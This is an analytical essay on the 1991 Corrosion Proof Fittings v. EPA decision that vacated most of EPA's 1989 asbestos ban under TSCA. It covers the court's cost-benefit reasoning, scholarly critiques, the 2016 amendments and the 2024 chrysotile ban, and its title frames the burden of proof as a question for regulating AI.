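# Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA: the failed asbestos ban and the burden of proof in regulating AI

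## Asbestos, the 1976 chemicals law and the 1989 ban

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a US federal appeals court vacated (cancelled) most of a national ban on asbestos, in an opinion by Judge Jerry E. Smith. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued the ban in July 1989, ten years after giving notice that it was considering one. It acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the US law on industrial chemicals, and the court decided that EPA had not gathered the evidence the law required. The case concerns the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce the evidence and to lose if it falls short. Governments that regulate AI systems must also decide whether the developer or the regulator bears that burden, both before a system's release and after it.

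### The material and its diseases

Asbestos is a natural fibrous material that resists fire and most solvents. Manufacturers used it in insulation, cement, building materials, fireproof clothing and brake linings. It slowly harms people who breathe in its fibers. According to EPA's *Asbestos* (1989), the notice that set out the ban, lung cancer generally appears 20 years or more after exposure. Mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lung or abdomen, takes 25 to 30 years. Most patients with either disease die within two years of diagnosis. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, disables people who have breathed in a lot of dust at work, and it can worsen long after they leave the job. Even short exposures can do damage. One group of factory workers had double the usual rate of lung cancer after less than two months in the plant.

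The delay between exposure and illness affects how a ban's costs compare with its benefits. A worker who breathed in asbestos dust in 1989 might not fall ill until 2015, so industry pays for a ban decades before the health benefits appear.

The dangers of asbestos were already known when EPA acted. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild 2023), a legal history that draws on EPA's archives, dates the first evidence of extra cancers among US asbestos workers to the 1930s and a broad scientific consensus to the 1960s. By low estimates, asbestos killed about 300,000 Americans in the twentieth century. The companies that fought the ban argued about low doses, types of fiber and the cost of the ban, and much less about whether asbestos could kill.

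### New chemicals and existing ones

President Ford (1976), in his *Statement on Signing the Toxic Substances Control Act*, described the law as a way to address problems that existing legislation did not cover, without overburdening industry. Both aims later came up in the dispute over asbestos. In the opening sections of the *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), the U.S. Congress declared that those who make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing data about them. It also told EPA not to "impede unduly" technological innovation, and to consider the environmental, economic and social impact of its actions.

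How much a company had to show depended on when its chemical reached the market. The maker of a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days before production began and hand over any test data it already had, but it generally didn't have to run new tests. If EPA had too little information for a reasoned evaluation, and the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, EPA could propose an order to prohibit or limit it. If the maker objected, the order did not take effect, and EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction. EPA could still hold up a new chemical by showing that data were missing and that the chemical might be dangerous.

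Chemicals already on the market when Congress passed TSCA, known as existing chemicals, could stay there. There were tens of thousands of them, including asbestos, and Rothschild notes that their makers did not have to test them for safety. EPA could order tests only by issuing a formal rule. For that it had to find that the data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that substantial quantities were reaching people or the environment. The agency therefore needed some evidence before it could demand more. To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to meet a higher standard and find that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk.

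### What section 6(a) asked of EPA

Section 6(a), the provision EPA used against asbestos, required the agency to have a "reasonable basis to conclude" that making, processing, selling, using or disposing of a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk". On its face, "reasonable basis" requires good reasons, not certainty. "Unreasonable risk" is harder to interpret because Congress did not define it. Congress did list what EPA had to consider: the chemical's effects on health and the environment, the extent of exposure, the chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes, and the economic consequences of the rule. EPA therefore read the term as a balance between the probability of harm and what society would lose by regulating, so even a grave risk might not be unreasonable if society would lose enough by removing it.

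Once EPA had made the finding, it had to act, but only "to the extent necessary to protect adequately" against the risk, which did not require eliminating it. EPA also had to use "the least burdensome requirements" that would provide this protection. Smith records that Senator Cannon, who sponsored this language, did not want the agency to impose one control when another would work and burden industry less.

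Congress gave EPA seven kinds of measure to choose from or combine:

1. Prohibit the chemical, or cap the total amount that companies may make or sell.
2. Prohibit or cap it for a particular use, or for a use above a set concentration.
3. Require warnings and instructions.
4. Require makers to keep records, and to monitor or test.
5. Prohibit or regulate a manner of commercial use.
6. Prohibit or regulate a manner of disposal.
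7. Make companies notify distributors and the public of the risk, and replace or buy back the chemical.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a summary for members of Congress, describes these tools as ranging in severity from a total ban to a warning label. The court went further and treated their numbering as a ranking from heaviest to lightest. That fits the top of the list better than the bottom, where a duty to buy back a product comes several places below a duty to label it. Section 6(a) also does not specify how EPA should show that a lighter measure would fail, whether by calculating the results of each one or by explaining why none would be enough, and much of the later argument depends on this omission.

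Congress also changed the test that courts would apply to rules under section 6(a). Judges usually overturn an agency's rule only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", but they must set aside a section 6(a) rule unless it is supported by "substantial evidence" in the rulemaking record taken as a whole. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. This is less than the weight of the evidence, so a rule can survive even if the record would also support the opposite conclusion. EPA argued that the two tests are much the same in practice. Smith disagreed and treated substantial evidence as the stricter test because Congress had specifically chosen it. The companies had to show that the rule was invalid, but EPA still had to justify its claim that the products it banned posed an unreasonable risk.

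### From notice to proposal, 1979 to 1986

EPA announced in October 1979 that it would explore using section 6 to regulate asbestos. A panel it appointed reviewed over one hundred studies and held public meetings. EPA concluded that asbestos fibers of any type or size could cause cancer at any level of exposure. This gave the agency a reason to favor a ban, since even controlled uses would not be entirely safe.

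After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, EPA, under its new head, Anne Gorsuch, stopped work on a regulation and tried to negotiate a voluntary phase-out with the industry. According to Rothschild, the agency's only serious step in those years was a 1982 rule that made companies report how they used asbestos. EPA resumed work on the regulation in late 1983, after Gorsuch had resigned, and by the following spring it had drafted two rules that together would have banned nearly all uses of asbestos.

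The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to review the drafts. Under a 1981 executive order, agencies had to send OMB an analysis of the costs and benefits of every major rule, and could not publish the rule until OMB finished its review. The order allowed 60 days for this, but OMB kept the asbestos drafts far longer, and in September 1984 it told EPA staff that it did not intend to release them.

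The budget office's stated objection was that EPA had to refer asbestos to another agency under section 9 of TSCA. That section provided for referral when another agency could reduce a chemical's risk sufficiently, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety rules, already limited asbestos dust. Informally, the budget office also told EPA that the ban was not cost-effective. The asbestos industry's trade association and the Canadian embassy had both lobbied the office. Ford's description of TSCA as a law for problems not already covered gives the legal argument some support. The wording of section 9 does not, because it left the decision to "the Administrator's discretion", and the Administrator is the head of EPA.

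EPA nevertheless gave way in February 1985, when acting deputy administrator A. James Barnes announced that the law required it to send its findings to OSHA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and that it could proceed only if those agencies could not or would not act (Education Week, 1985). Representative John Dingell, whose House subcommittee oversaw EPA, asked the agency to suspend any transfer and began investigating the budget office's part in the decision. By late March, Education Week (1985) was running the headline *E.P.A. Shifts Stance on Asbestos Rule Again*. The subcommittee eventually called the budget office's interference an unlawful abuse of power. The budget office relented under this pressure, and EPA published a single new proposal in January 1986.

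The dispute continued after OSHA sharply cut its workplace limit in June 1986, to 0.2 fibers per cubic centimeter of air. The limit had been 12 when OSHA first regulated asbestos in 1971. EPA responded that thousands of workers would still face a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 at the new limit, and that OSHA could not protect people exposed to asbestos outside work. It argued that only TSCA covered a product's whole life, from mining to disposal.

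### The final rule

The 1986 proposal offered several options, from labeling to a three-stage ban on all asbestos products within ten years. Most US agencies need only publish a proposal and take written comments, but TSCA added an oral hearing and, on disputed facts, cross-examination. Twenty-five groups testified, and EPA officials sat through nine days of questioning. The agency then updated its data, took comments on the new figures in 1988 and allowed another round of cross-examination that September. The final record ran to more than 45,000 pages. Rothschild calculates that the negotiations under Gorsuch, the budget office's hold and the hearing procedures took up nearly seven of the ten years, so it is misleading to call the period a decade of analysis, as critics of TSCA often do.

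The rule of July 12, 1989 covered products that accounted for about 94 percent of US asbestos consumption. EPA scheduled each stage of the ban for when it expected adequate substitutes to be available.

| Stage | Manufacture and import end | Sales end | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 1990 | August 1992 | Roofing and flooring felt, floor tile, cement sheet, clothing, new uses |
| 2 | August 1993 | August 1994 | Most gaskets, clutch and transmission parts, brakes for new vehicles |
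| 3 | August 1996 | August 1997 | Cement pipe and shingles, coatings, most paper products, replacement brakes |

A company could apply for an exemption from the ban. To get one for an existing product, it had to show that it had tried in good faith to develop a substitute and that continued use would not pose an unreasonable risk. EPA said explicitly that the burden of proof was on the applicant. Under the 1976 law, EPA had to justify a ban, but once this one took effect, the burden would have shifted to companies seeking to exempt their products.

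EPA estimated that the rule would prevent 202 cancer cases over 13 years, or 148 with discounting. Discounting reduces the value of future benefits, here by 3 percent a year, so a case prevented ten years from now counts as about three quarters of a case. The estimated cost was $459 million if substitutes became 1 percent cheaper each year, and $807 million if they did not. Smith rounds this to 202 or 148 lives at $450–800 million. EPA was counting cases, not deaths, but these cancers are so lethal that the difference is small. The average cost was roughly $2.3 million to $5.4 million per case, but it varied enormously between products.

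EPA's estimate had been much higher in 1986, when it expected to prevent about 1,000 cases or more, depending on the option. About 475 of those cases came from products, including vinyl-asbestos floor tile, that nobody in the United States still made or imported by 1989. Total asbestos consumption had fallen from about 240,000 metric tons in 1984 to under 85,000 in 1987. Market changes during the years of delay had therefore already removed part of the harm the rule could have prevented. EPA had also changed how it calculated the estimate, by shortening the period it counted and revising its health model.

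EPA also put no number on asbestosis, cancers at other sites in the body, the cost of treatment, or fibers that would build up in the environment. When an agency names a harm that its rule would prevent but gives no figure for it, lawyers call preventing that harm an unquantified benefit. EPA thought these benefits strengthened its case, and it described its estimates as cautious.

A figure in note 10 of the opinion does not match the rule. EPA had no exposure measurements for some jobs, so it used measurements from similar work, a method it called "analogous exposure". Smith writes in the note that without these data the discounted benefit would drop from 168 deaths avoided to 120, so the method had raised the total by more than a third. But EPA gives the drop as 148 to 120 in both passages where it reports this comparison, and Smith uses 148 as the discounted figure elsewhere in the opinion.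 The 168 looks like a slip. The true increase is about 23 percent, so these data mattered less to the rule as a whole than the note suggests, though they mattered a great deal for a few products.

TSCA allowed opponents to challenge such a rule directly in a regional court of appeals, and manufacturers soon did so in the Fifth Circuit. According to EPA, the ban that remained after the litigation covered new uses of asbestos and five older products: flooring felt, rollboard, corrugated paper, commercial paper and specialty paper.

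## Why the court struck down the ban

The Fifth Circuit decided the case on October 18, 1991. Writing for a panel of three judges, Smith accepted that asbestos causes fatal disease and that EPA could use TSCA to regulate it across many industries instead of leaving it to OSHA and other agencies. The court ruled that a Canadian mining company and several Canadian unions could not challenge the ban, because TSCA directs EPA to consider the national economy, not foreign ones. The remaining challengers won on their argument that EPA had not justified a ban.

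### Nothing between the existing rules and a ban

EPA had compared adding no regulation under TSCA, which would let companies go on selling asbestos products under OSHA's limits, with ending production of them entirely. It did not estimate the cost of intermediate measures, such as warning labels or stricter dust controls, or the number of lives they would save.

Smith's objection is hard to answer, because the world would be a little safer without almost any product, so a comparison of this kind could justify banning nearly everything. It also can't show whether a cheaper measure would have brought most of the benefit, which EPA seems to need to know under a law that calls for the least burdensome adequate measure. The court therefore said that once EPA has shown that a product is dangerous, it should start with the least burdensome measure listed in section 6(a), work out the costs and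 benefits, and move to a stricter one only if that measure falls short. EPA had looked at five versions of the ban, but Smith noted that they differed only in their dates.

EPA had argued that no level of exposure was free of risk. Smith replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. EPA's better argument was that workplace controls often failed. In its 1989 rule, EPA reported that 91 of 655 establishments in recent OSHA inspections exceeded the limit for airborne asbestos. The average reading for all 655 was 45 percent above the limit. Respirators worked only if they fitted well and workers wore them conscientiously, and they did not protect people nearby. Private brake shops often paid mechanics by the job, which discouraged slow, careful work.

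The court gave this evidence little weight. In a footnote, Smith wrote that an agency must assume the government will make reasonable efforts to enforce its own rules, and that the remedy for poor enforcement is better enforcement. This assumption stops an agency from using its own failures to justify heavier regulation, but it also means the comparison ignores poor enforcement, which affects how many people a lighter rule would protect. Smith even faulted EPA for measuring the ban's benefits against existing workplace conditions rather than against workplaces with the best available controls. EPA estimated that fewer than one in ten brake repair shops used such controls.

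### The dangers of substitutes

EPA declined to weigh the harm that replacement materials might do. It reasoned that asbestos posed a proven and serious risk, and that regulation should not wait until someone had measured the risk of every substitute. Smith answered that "a death is a death", whichever material causes it. The court did not require EPA to seek out and test every substitute, but once a challenger produced credible evidence that a likely replacement was dangerous, EPA had to compare its risks with those of asbestos.

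The evidence on brakes came from a study that EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The study found that many substitutes, especially for replacement brakes, would not be available soon and might not be safe. One of its authors predicted in written testimony that extra deaths from skidding would outweigh any health benefit, but the study itself concluded only that more research was necessary, as Smith acknowledged in a closing footnote. The study therefore raised a serious question about road safety but did not show that the ban would kill more people than it saved.

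The question mainly concerned older vehicles. Nearly all new ones already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and Smith thought a ban for new vehicles looked reasonable. Owners of older cars would have had to put a different material into brake systems designed around asbestos. EPA expected the federal highway safety agency to regulate the new replacement brakes, but the court held that EPA could not justify a ban with a rule that another agency might write later.

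The likely substitutes for asbestos pipe were iron pipe and PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer in humans. EPA acknowledged that making PVC might carry the same individual cancer risk as making asbestos pipe. It dismissed similar evidence about iron pipe as a probable overestimate, without supporting analysis. Smith also cited a separate EPA estimate that PVC plants might cause up to twenty cancer deaths a year, far more than the pipe ban would prevent.

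That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the twenty deaths a year covered PVC plants in general, while the ban would have been responsible only for the extra PVC that replaced asbestos pipe. Smith also noted that strict controls might have cut the toll to one death a year. He gives another figure, of up to 260 deaths over thirteen years from swallowing vinyl chloride, but this is probably the same estimate, since twenty deaths a year for thirteen years is 260. Still, EPA could have calculated the effect of the extra PVC but had not.

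Some asbestos products had no adequate substitute. EPA argued that a ban would encourage companies to invent one, and that they could apply for an exemption if they failed. Smith agreed that bans can lead to innovation, but not that the exemption made a ban harmless. EPA planned to grant exemptions only in "very limited circumstances", and it could not lighten its own burden of proof by making companies persuade it to grant one.

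### Estimates adopted after the hearings

EPA adopted its "analogous exposure" estimates, which it based on similar work, only after the hearings had closed, so the companies could not comment on the method or question EPA's witnesses about it. EPA replied that it had already published the underlying data, but the court held that this was not adequate notice.

The estimates mattered most for gaskets, where excluding them cut the benefit of the ban from 32.24 discounted lives to 6.68. Smith also pointed out that EPA now put the number of workers involved at more than 50,000, while a 1984 estimate had counted only 768 people installing and removing gaskets. EPA had not explained the difference. It had also wrongly refused to let the companies cross-examine some of its witnesses, though the court would not have overturned the rule for that alone.

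Wecker (1994) criticizes the decision in *A Hard Look at A Soft Analysis*, objecting that EPA had calculated its results both with and without the disputed estimates. This objection is strong for brakes, where the two sets of figures are identical, but weak for gaskets. The companies could see how much the estimates mattered for gaskets, but they had no chance to test whether the estimates were sound.

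### The cost of each life saved

Smith took the following figures from EPA's own tables. The cost ranges depend on whether substitutes would become cheaper over time.

| Product | Lives saved | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
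| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |

Smith asked whether Congress could have thought it reasonable to spend $200–300 million to save about seven lives, or $30–40 million each. Wecker found it unclear where the per-life figure came from. Smith appears to have combined the bans on pipe, shingles, coatings and paper, which together would save about seven lives at a cost of $201–447 million, so he understated the upper end. He also said he was counting lives without discounting, which favored EPA, but his figure for pipe is discounted. Without discounting, the pipe ban would save 4.3 lives at $30–53 million each, which is still very expensive.

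EPA expected that banning friction products, mainly brakes, would save more than 102 discounted lives at a comparatively low cost, and Smith called this the agency's most impressive work. Wecker reports that the cost of preventing one cancer case ranged from $190,000 for replacement drum brake linings to $637.9 million for automatic transmission parts. EPA's published totals implied an average of a few million dollars and did not show this range. The cost argument against banning shingles was overwhelming, but it did not apply to brakes.

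The court did not decide how much is too much to spend on saving a life. Nakayama (1992), in *No Death Penalty for Asbestos Under TSCA*, defends the decision but concedes that it gives agencies almost no guidance. Nakayama proposes comparing a rule with what the same money could achieve elsewhere, and notes that some pollution rules saved lives for about $1 million each. Nakayama suggests a ceiling equal to the economy's output per workplace death, which averaged about $50 million. The bans on paper and gaskets would have cost well under that per life saved, so even a defender of the decision proposed a limit that some bans in the table would have met.

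In another footnote, Smith himself compared the ban's benefits with deaths from swallowing toothpicks, about one a year in the United States. Over thirteen years, that would be more than twice the number of deaths EPA expected to prevent by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings. Smith offered this as an example of EPA rejecting rules that would save more lives for less money. But he gave no cost for preventing toothpick deaths, so the comparison shows only that the risk from those asbestos products was small.

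### Thirteen years and the "trump card"

EPA admitted that the pipe ban was expensive but argued that the lives it would save after 2000, when the agency's calculations ended, justified the cost. Smith accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case, but said they were not a "trump card" that could justify any cost. EPA could have estimated the later benefits but had left them out by choosing a thirteen-year period. It could not then rely on large, unquantified benefits to justify a ban that looked unreasonable on the figures it had.

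This is the most convincing of the court's criticisms of EPA's calculations. EPA had explained that thirteen years ran well past the last stage of the ban, and Wecker adds that forecasts are more accurate over short periods. Both points are reasons to be cautious about benefits after 2000, and make it harder to see why those benefits should decide the matter.

Smith misleadingly describes the lives as saved "over the next thirteen years". According to Wecker, EPA counted the deaths it linked to products made between 1987 and 2000. Since the cancers usually take at least twenty years to appear, most of those deaths would come after 2000. A longer period would have added deaths from products made later and the cost of doing without those products.

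The court also objected to how EPA discounted lives. It held that EPA must discount benefits if it discounted costs, and that it should discount from the date of injury, not the date of exposure. Suppose a worker breathes in asbestos in 1995 and dies of cancer in 2025. At 3 percent a year, EPA discounted only the eight years from 1987 to 1995, so it counted this death as 0.79 of a death in 1987. The court's method would discount all 38 years from 1987 to 2025 and count it as about 0.33. If every death came thirty years after exposure, EPA's total of 148 discounted cases would fall to about 61, and the cost per case would more than double.

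Counting thirty years instead of thirteen would have the opposite effect, increasing the discounted benefits by about 84 percent if the ban prevented the same amount of exposure every year. With both changes, the total would be about three quarters of EPA's original figure. But costs that recur each year would also grow by about 84 percent, so the longer period would do little to reduce the cost per life saved. The court's corrections would therefore probably have made the expensive bans look worse.

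Wecker argues that these choices belonged to EPA because whether a future life should count for less is a value judgment, and parents may care more about their children's lives than their own. Smith reasoned that discounting only the costs would distort the comparison, but he left the length of the counting period to EPA and accepted its 3 percent rate and its assumption about falling prices.

### What survived

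EPA could still ban products that had already left the US market, because TSCA covers chemicals that "will present" a risk and companies might bring the products back. It could also ban uses not yet invented, although it had no way to estimate their costs and benefits. Smith was willing to rely on the exemption procedure and let a company that wanted to revive an old product make its case to EPA. In effect, the burden of proof shifted from EPA to companies once a product had left the market.

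EPA then asked about products that companies had stopped making because of the first stage of the ban. On November 15, 1991, the court replied that the surviving ban covered only products that nobody was making, importing or processing on July 12, 1989, the date of the rule. Companies could therefore resume making anything they had stopped making because of the ban. The court left any factual disputes to EPA. The agency's final list of five felt and paper products does not match its 1989 tables, which had listed floor tile and protective clothing as out of US production.

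The court did not overturn EPA's scientific judgments. The companies had argued that chrysotile, the main commercial type of asbestos, was less dangerous than other types, and that short fibers might be harmless. EPA had found the evidence inconclusive and treated all fibers alike. Smith held that the agency was entitled to make such decisions and could reason the same way again. The court vacated the rest of the rule and returned it to EPA, which could have tried again with a fuller analysis. But as Rothschild notes, EPA did not use its power under the 1976 law to seek another ban.

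### Did the court read the statute correctly?

Wecker mainly objects that the court added requirements that are not in the statute. On this view, "least burdensome" ranks only the measures that protect people adequately, so the cost of labels and dust controls was irrelevant if EPA had good reason to think they were inadequate. Wecker also points out that Congress expressly asked for a cost comparison when EPA chooses between TSCA and another law, but not when it chooses among the measures in section 6(a). EPA did calculate costs and benefits for fourteen combinations of bans and gradually shrinking quotas, though none relied on labels or workplace controls.

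Smith's own words give this objection some support. He wrote that Congress had not demanded an "exhaustive, full-scale cost-benefit analysis", and that an agency may use its judgment without relying strictly on numbers. Both statements are hard to reconcile with a duty to calculate the costs and benefits of every option.

The best reply is that EPA cannot know a measure is the "least" burdensome without comparing it with others. EPA's own brief accepted that a ban was proper only if nothing else would deal adequately with the risk. Senator Cannon's 1976 statement supports this reading, since it opposed a control "if there are other controls that are effective and are less burdensome". Nakayama adds that the committee that settled the final text chose the substantial evidence test so that courts would check EPA's decisions against the record.

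This shows that EPA had to compare measures and record its reasons, but not that it had to put a figure on each measure. Cannon's word "effective" even supports Wecker's position, because it limits the comparison to controls that work. Nakayama concedes that a strict reading would "eviscerate" TSCA, since a challenger could always propose a slightly narrower rule, and suggests requiring only a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose. Even on that reading, EPA had to explain for each product why lighter measures would fail. A general argument about the dangers of asbestos was not enough to justify a ban on shingles that would save a third of a life.

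The dispute matters most for brakes on new vehicles. Smith thought the substitutes were safe and the ban seemed reasonable, and said the court might have upheld it if EPA had properly considered the alternatives. EPA expected this ban and the one on heavy-duty brake blocks to save about 15 discounted lives together. It expected the ban on replacement brakes to save another 88, but it had also left the road safety question unanswered for those brakes, so Wecker's reading alone would not have been enough to uphold that ban.

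## Was the law or EPA's analysis at fault?

After 1991, EPA officials, environmental groups and many members of Congress blamed the law. They argued that if ten years of work and a 45,000-page record could not justify a ban on asbestos, EPA had no hope of banning anything else. Rothschild uses internal documents from the National Archives to argue instead that EPA could have justified the ban under the 1976 law, but failed to count or put a price on most of the benefits. In 2016 Congress removed the parts of the law that critics blamed most, and in 2026 the Fifth Circuit decided challenges to two of the rules that followed. Those events partly test both explanations.

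### The case against the law

In 1994 EPA officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that after the asbestos decision they would probably not attempt another comprehensive ban under section 6. E. Donald Elliott, EPA's general counsel when the court ruled, later said that having to consider every other way of regulating was "impossible and impractical". James Jones, who ran EPA's chemicals office, told Congress in 2015 that the agency could almost always quantify costs but often could not quantify risks. A test that compares quantified costs with quantified risks therefore favors leaving a chemical unregulated.

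Jones's argument is good for many chemicals, because scientists often can't say how many illnesses a given exposure will cause, but it fits asbestos badly. Decades of studies on exposed workers had linked asbestos dose to disease unusually clearly, so EPA could estimate deaths. EPA's later inaction also doesn't show that a second attempt would have failed.

### What EPA left out

The staff who wrote the ban objected on principle to putting a price on life. According to a note on a 1984 draft report, "some simple number" could not represent the risk of cancer. The staff calculated that the 1984 drafts would cost $0.83 million per cancer case prevented, but they would not say what preventing a case was worth. EPA's own guidelines, issued in December 1983, suggested $400,000 to $7 million per life, and Rothschild found that the agency put a monetary value on the harm prevented in most of its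 other environmental rules from those years.

The staff had a legal basis for refusing. According to the House committee report on the 1976 law, weighing costs against benefits did not require a formal analysis with a monetary value for each risk. The staff also had reason to distrust the White House budget office, which wanted EPA to discount future cancer cases by 10 percent a year. At that rate, preventing a death 30 years from now counts less than 6 percent as much as preventing one today, compared with 41 percent at the 3 percent rate EPA eventually used.

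But EPA also left out deaths that it had the data to estimate. It counted only lung cancer and mesothelioma in certain groups of workers, although its records suggested that other asbestos diseases would add 10 to 20 percent to the total. It left out the general public. One of its drafts put the risk to people in cities at 1 in 100,000, which Rothschild converts into 1,750 deaths, compared with the 2,279 EPA counted among workers. EPA later assumed that the stricter workplace limit of 1986 would protect workers, though many of its experts doubted this. Nearly two thirds of exposed workers were at sites too small for workplace safety inspections.

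She then recalculates the benefits. For the 1984 drafts, she values each life at $3.7 million, the middle of EPA's range, and spreads the deaths over 30 years, starting 15 years after the rule. The table shows her results at a 3 percent discount rate. She gives no separate cost at that rate for the 1986 proposal, but EPA's cost estimate had not changed since 1984.

| Version of the ban | Deaths prevented | Value of benefits | Cost |
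|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 drafts | About 4,400 (EPA counted 2,279) | $7.5 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 1986 proposal | About ten times EPA's 1,000 | Over $20 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 1989 rule | 202 (EPA's own count) | $330 million | $450 million |

Her case is strongest for the 1984 ban, and probably stronger than she makes it. EPA put the cost at $1.9 billion with a 10 percent discount rate, and she converts this to $5.8 billion at 3 percent, which looks too high. If the costs fell evenly over the 15 years, the figure would be about $3 billion, and even if they all fell in the last year, it would be only $5.1 billion. On her method, preventing the 2,279 deaths that EPA did count would be worth almost $4 billion. At 3 percent, the ban might therefore have passed a cost-benefit test even without the deaths she adds, though at 10 percent it would have failed even with all of them.

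The 1986 result is much less reliable. It uses a National Academy of Sciences estimate that asbestos gave city dwellers a lifetime cancer risk of up to 7 in 100,000. The Academy warned against treating such figures as definitive. Rothschild also assumes that the ban would have eliminated all of this risk, but a ban on new products would not have removed the asbestos already in buildings. EPA could reasonably have counted some of these deaths, but not all.

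The court ruled on the 1989 version, and for that version her recalculation leaves the benefits below the costs. EPA would have needed to count about 275 deaths instead of 202 to match a cost of $450 million, and almost 500 to match its higher estimate of $807 million. Adding 10 to 20 percent for other diseases would not have been enough, so the result depends on how many deaths EPA could have added among the public or among workers without effective protection.

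A favorable total for the whole ban would not have saved every part of it, because the court looked at each product separately. Even at $7 million per life, the top of EPA's range, the bans on pipe and shingles would have cost many times the value of their benefits. Putting a dollar value on the benefits would have helped most with brakes, where the ban cost relatively little, but it would not have answered the court's question about road safety or supplied the missing comparison with less burdensome measures. Rothschild accepts that the court was right to ask for that comparison. She thinks three or four alternatives would have been enough, which is in line with EPA's guidelines at the time.

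### Why EPA did not try again

The full Fifth Circuit refused EPA's request to rehear the case, and the government did not take it to the Supreme Court. Charles Elkins, a former director of the toxics office who had helped write the ban, said in 2010 that he could not persuade Linda Fisher, the political appointee in charge, to request an appeal. He believed she thought EPA was regulating more heavily than the risk justified.

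Several officials thought EPA could redo the rule. Elliott had complained about the burden, but he believed the judges wanted some evidence that the agency had considered less drastic measures and had a rational basis for rejecting them. Elkins thought the agency had already done most of the work on substitutes but had explained it badly. Mark Greenwood, who later ran the office, doubted that he could have found anyone willing to work on another section 6 rule. Fisher recalled that companies were giving up asbestos faster than EPA could write a new rule. EPA turned to voluntary agreements instead.

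Rothschild concludes that politics, not the law, kept EPA from reissuing the ban. The interviews support her to the extent that well-placed lawyers and managers thought a second attempt could succeed. But politics and law are harder to separate in the interviews than in her conclusion, because the ruling itself had demoralized the staff. They had lost ten years' work to a demanding court and had an obvious reason not to start again. The interviewees were also recalling events from about two decades earlier, and some of them had disagreed with each other at the time.

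### How far asbestos use fell without a ban

Fisher was right about the market. US asbestos consumption peaked in 1973 and had fallen to less than a third of that level by Reagan's first term. According to EPA, it then fell by about another two thirds between 1984 and 1987. Together, these figures suggest that consumption had fallen nearly 90 percent from its peak before EPA issued its ban. The decline continued after the court struck down the ban, and when EPA returned to asbestos in the 2020s, it found only a few uses left to ban.

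Lawsuits probably contributed to the decline in asbestos use. In 1973, the year consumption peaked, the Fifth Circuit decided *Borel v. Fibreboard*, an insulation worker's case that opened the way for modern asbestos litigation. By the mid-1980s, workers and their families were filing thousands of asbestos suits a year. Workplace limits also raised the cost of using asbestos and reduced the harm it did. EPA estimated that the 1986 limit would cut future cancer cases from new products almost in half, to 1,325, if employers complied.

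No one can say how much each of these contributed to the decline. Buyers were also learning about the danger, substitutes were improving, and some companies switched because they expected the ban to take effect. The fall in use gives EPA a reason, largely unrelated to the wording of the law, for not reissuing the rule. It also made a new ban harder to justify, because the ban would have prevented fewer deaths.

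### What Congress changed in 2016

Democrats who wanted to reform TSCA treated asbestos as proof that the law did not work. An early bill, in 2010, would have made companies show that their chemicals were safe. Congress did not go that far. The 2016 amendments left the burden of proof with EPA but changed what it had to prove:

- EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs or other "nonrisk factors".
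- The duty to use the least burdensome requirement is gone. EPA must regulate "to the extent necessary" so that the chemical no longer presents the risk.
- EPA no longer has to hold the oral hearings that slowed the 1989 rule.

Congress kept the term "unreasonable risk" and left it undefined. For cancer, EPA generally looks for a risk above a threshold that ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, depending on who is exposed. EPA must still consider costs, benefits and cost-effectiveness when it chooses a restriction, and courts still apply the substantial evidence test. Congress also barely changed section 9, on referring chemicals to other agencies, although the budget office had used it to block the asbestos ban.

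In exchange, Republicans and the chemical industry got tighter limits on state laws. By the 2010s states had passed more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals, and manufacturers wanted a single national standard. Under the 1976 law, a state could ban a chemical even if EPA had regulated it. Now, if EPA finds that a use poses no unreasonable risk, states generally cannot restrict that use. Restrictions from before April 22, 2016, remain valid, however, and states can apply for waivers.

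Rothschild considers this a bad trade. She argues that the amendments moved the old problem to an earlier stage, because officials can still decide which diseases, people and sources of exposure to count when they assess the risk. EPA's 2020 evaluation of asbestos supports her view. In it, the agency again counted only lung cancer and mesothelioma, and cleared 16 of the 32 uses it examined. Undercounting in 2020 was more damaging than it would have been in 1989, because it could also stop states from acting.

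### The chrysotile ban

In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the one type of asbestos still in commercial use. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) lists the main uses as filters in plants that make chlorine, gaskets, oilfield brake blocks and replacement vehicle brakes. The bans take effect over months to years. In 2025, under a new administration, EPA began to reconsider the rule but stopped that July.

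The chrysotile ban could have tested the 2016 amendments well, because EPA had again counted very few benefits. According to Rothschild, the analysis for the 2022 proposal valued the cancer cases the ban would prevent at a few thousand dollars. EPA had assumed that protective equipment would work and had ignored the general public. The court that rejected the bans on pipe and shingles in 1991 would hardly have accepted such figures under the old law. If the same court had upheld the chrysotile ban under the amended law, that would have been good evidence that the old cost test was a real obstacle.

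Chemical industry associations argued that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and a coalition of health groups, firefighters and doctors argued that it did not go far enough. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge without ruling on these arguments. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Engelhardt (2026) wrote for the court that none of the challengers had shown standing, a concrete injury that gives them the right to sue. EPA had not initially raised the issue, and the judges brought it up themselves a few days before the hearing.

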